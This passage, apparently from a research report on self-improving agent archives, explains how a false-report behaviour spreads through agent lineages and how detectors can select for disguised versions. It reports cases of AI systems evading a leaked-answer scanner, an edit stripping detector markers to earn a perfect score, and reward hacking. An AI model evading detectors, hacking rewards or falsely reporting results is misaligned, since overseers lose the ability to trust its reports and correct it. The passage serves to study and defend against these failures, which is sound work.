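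A record of descent shows which agents to treat. In the first run of the example tree, the false-report line began in agent 3, so the affected clade is agents 3, 5, 6 and 7. In the second run, it began separately in agents 5, 8 and 9, so retiring agent 3's clade would needlessly remove agents 3 and 6 and miss agents 8 and 9. For merged agents, the record must include every parent. Wang and colleagues couldn't trace findings through ADAS, an earlier agent-design system, because its published records don't link parents to children.

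Searching all stored code for the exact line is quicker, but it misses copies that the proposer has reworded. With the record, developers know which descendants to probe for them.

Cleaning only the best agent isn't enough in an archive that never deletes anything. In the earlier example with one strong founder, four equally good children and ten weak agents, the next parent had an 82% chance of carrying the stray line. Cleaning just one of the four children would lower that to 62%. Retiring the whole clade would reduce the chance to zero but leave only agents that score 20%. Replacing each carrier with a clean copy avoids this loss, as long as the copies still work.

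### When a detector rewards concealment

A check that affects which agents reproduce also favours agents that evade it. Before the check, a false-report line might have been a neutral passenger, whether visible or disguised. Once the check bars some carriers from reproducing, an edit that disguises the line helps an agent reproduce, so selection can favour the hidden version.

How serious this is depends on whether the behaviour is tied to a gain. Suppose a check bars 75% of agents with the visible line, 10% of those with a disguised version and, by mistake, 6% of clean agents. If the line is neutral, disguised carriers do much better than visible ones but slightly worse than clean agents. Deleting the line is therefore at least as good as hiding it, and the outcome depends largely on which edit the proposer writes more often.

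The result is different if the behaviour is a side effect of an edit that raises the score from 20% to 30%, which multiplies an agent's weight by 2.5 under the DGM's rule. Selection after the check then works against the visible behaviour, since clean agents do 1.5 times as well as visible carriers. But it favours the hidden behaviour even more strongly, since disguised carriers do 2.4 times as well as clean agents.

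There is little direct evidence of this happening in an archive. The closest case is node 114, which received a perfect score after an edit removed the markers the detector needed. In Evo-Bench, a scanner looked for leaked benchmark answers, and one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, tried to evade it. A separate AI audit of the full records caught the attempts, and Huang and colleagues set the affected scores to zero. The Evo-Bench case shows that a model may try to evade a detector, but not that evasion spreads by selection.

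Fewer detections don't necessarily mean fewer unwanted behaviours. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training two language models with no reward for confirmed reward hacks. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout, but this excludes any hacks the detector missed. Better detectors can help. In Eicher's simulation, a test that adapted to common deceptive beliefs helped reduce their share.

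Another response is to keep some probes out of selection. Srikanth and colleagues did this with their reward-hacking tests for AIDE², so the run did not reward agents for passing them. Yu and colleagues also kept a measure of code diversity out of selection, because random rewriting alone would have raised it.

Such probes don't remove anything by themselves, but if developers discard agents that fail them, the probes become part of selection. Suppose 50% of runs produce a final agent without the behaviour, 40% produce one that has it and fails the probe, and 10% produce one with a hidden form that passes. Discarding the failures reduces the share of agents with the behaviour from 50% to 17%, but all the remaining cases are hidden, and agents with the hidden form have risen from 10% to 17% of the total.

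Developers can limit this effect by investigating when an agent fails a probe, rather than rerunning the search until one passes. They can trace the behaviour to an edit, remove the edit or change the scoring, and check the result with new probes. Each decision still reveals something about what the probes detect, so a probe that has guided many decisions is no longer an independent test.
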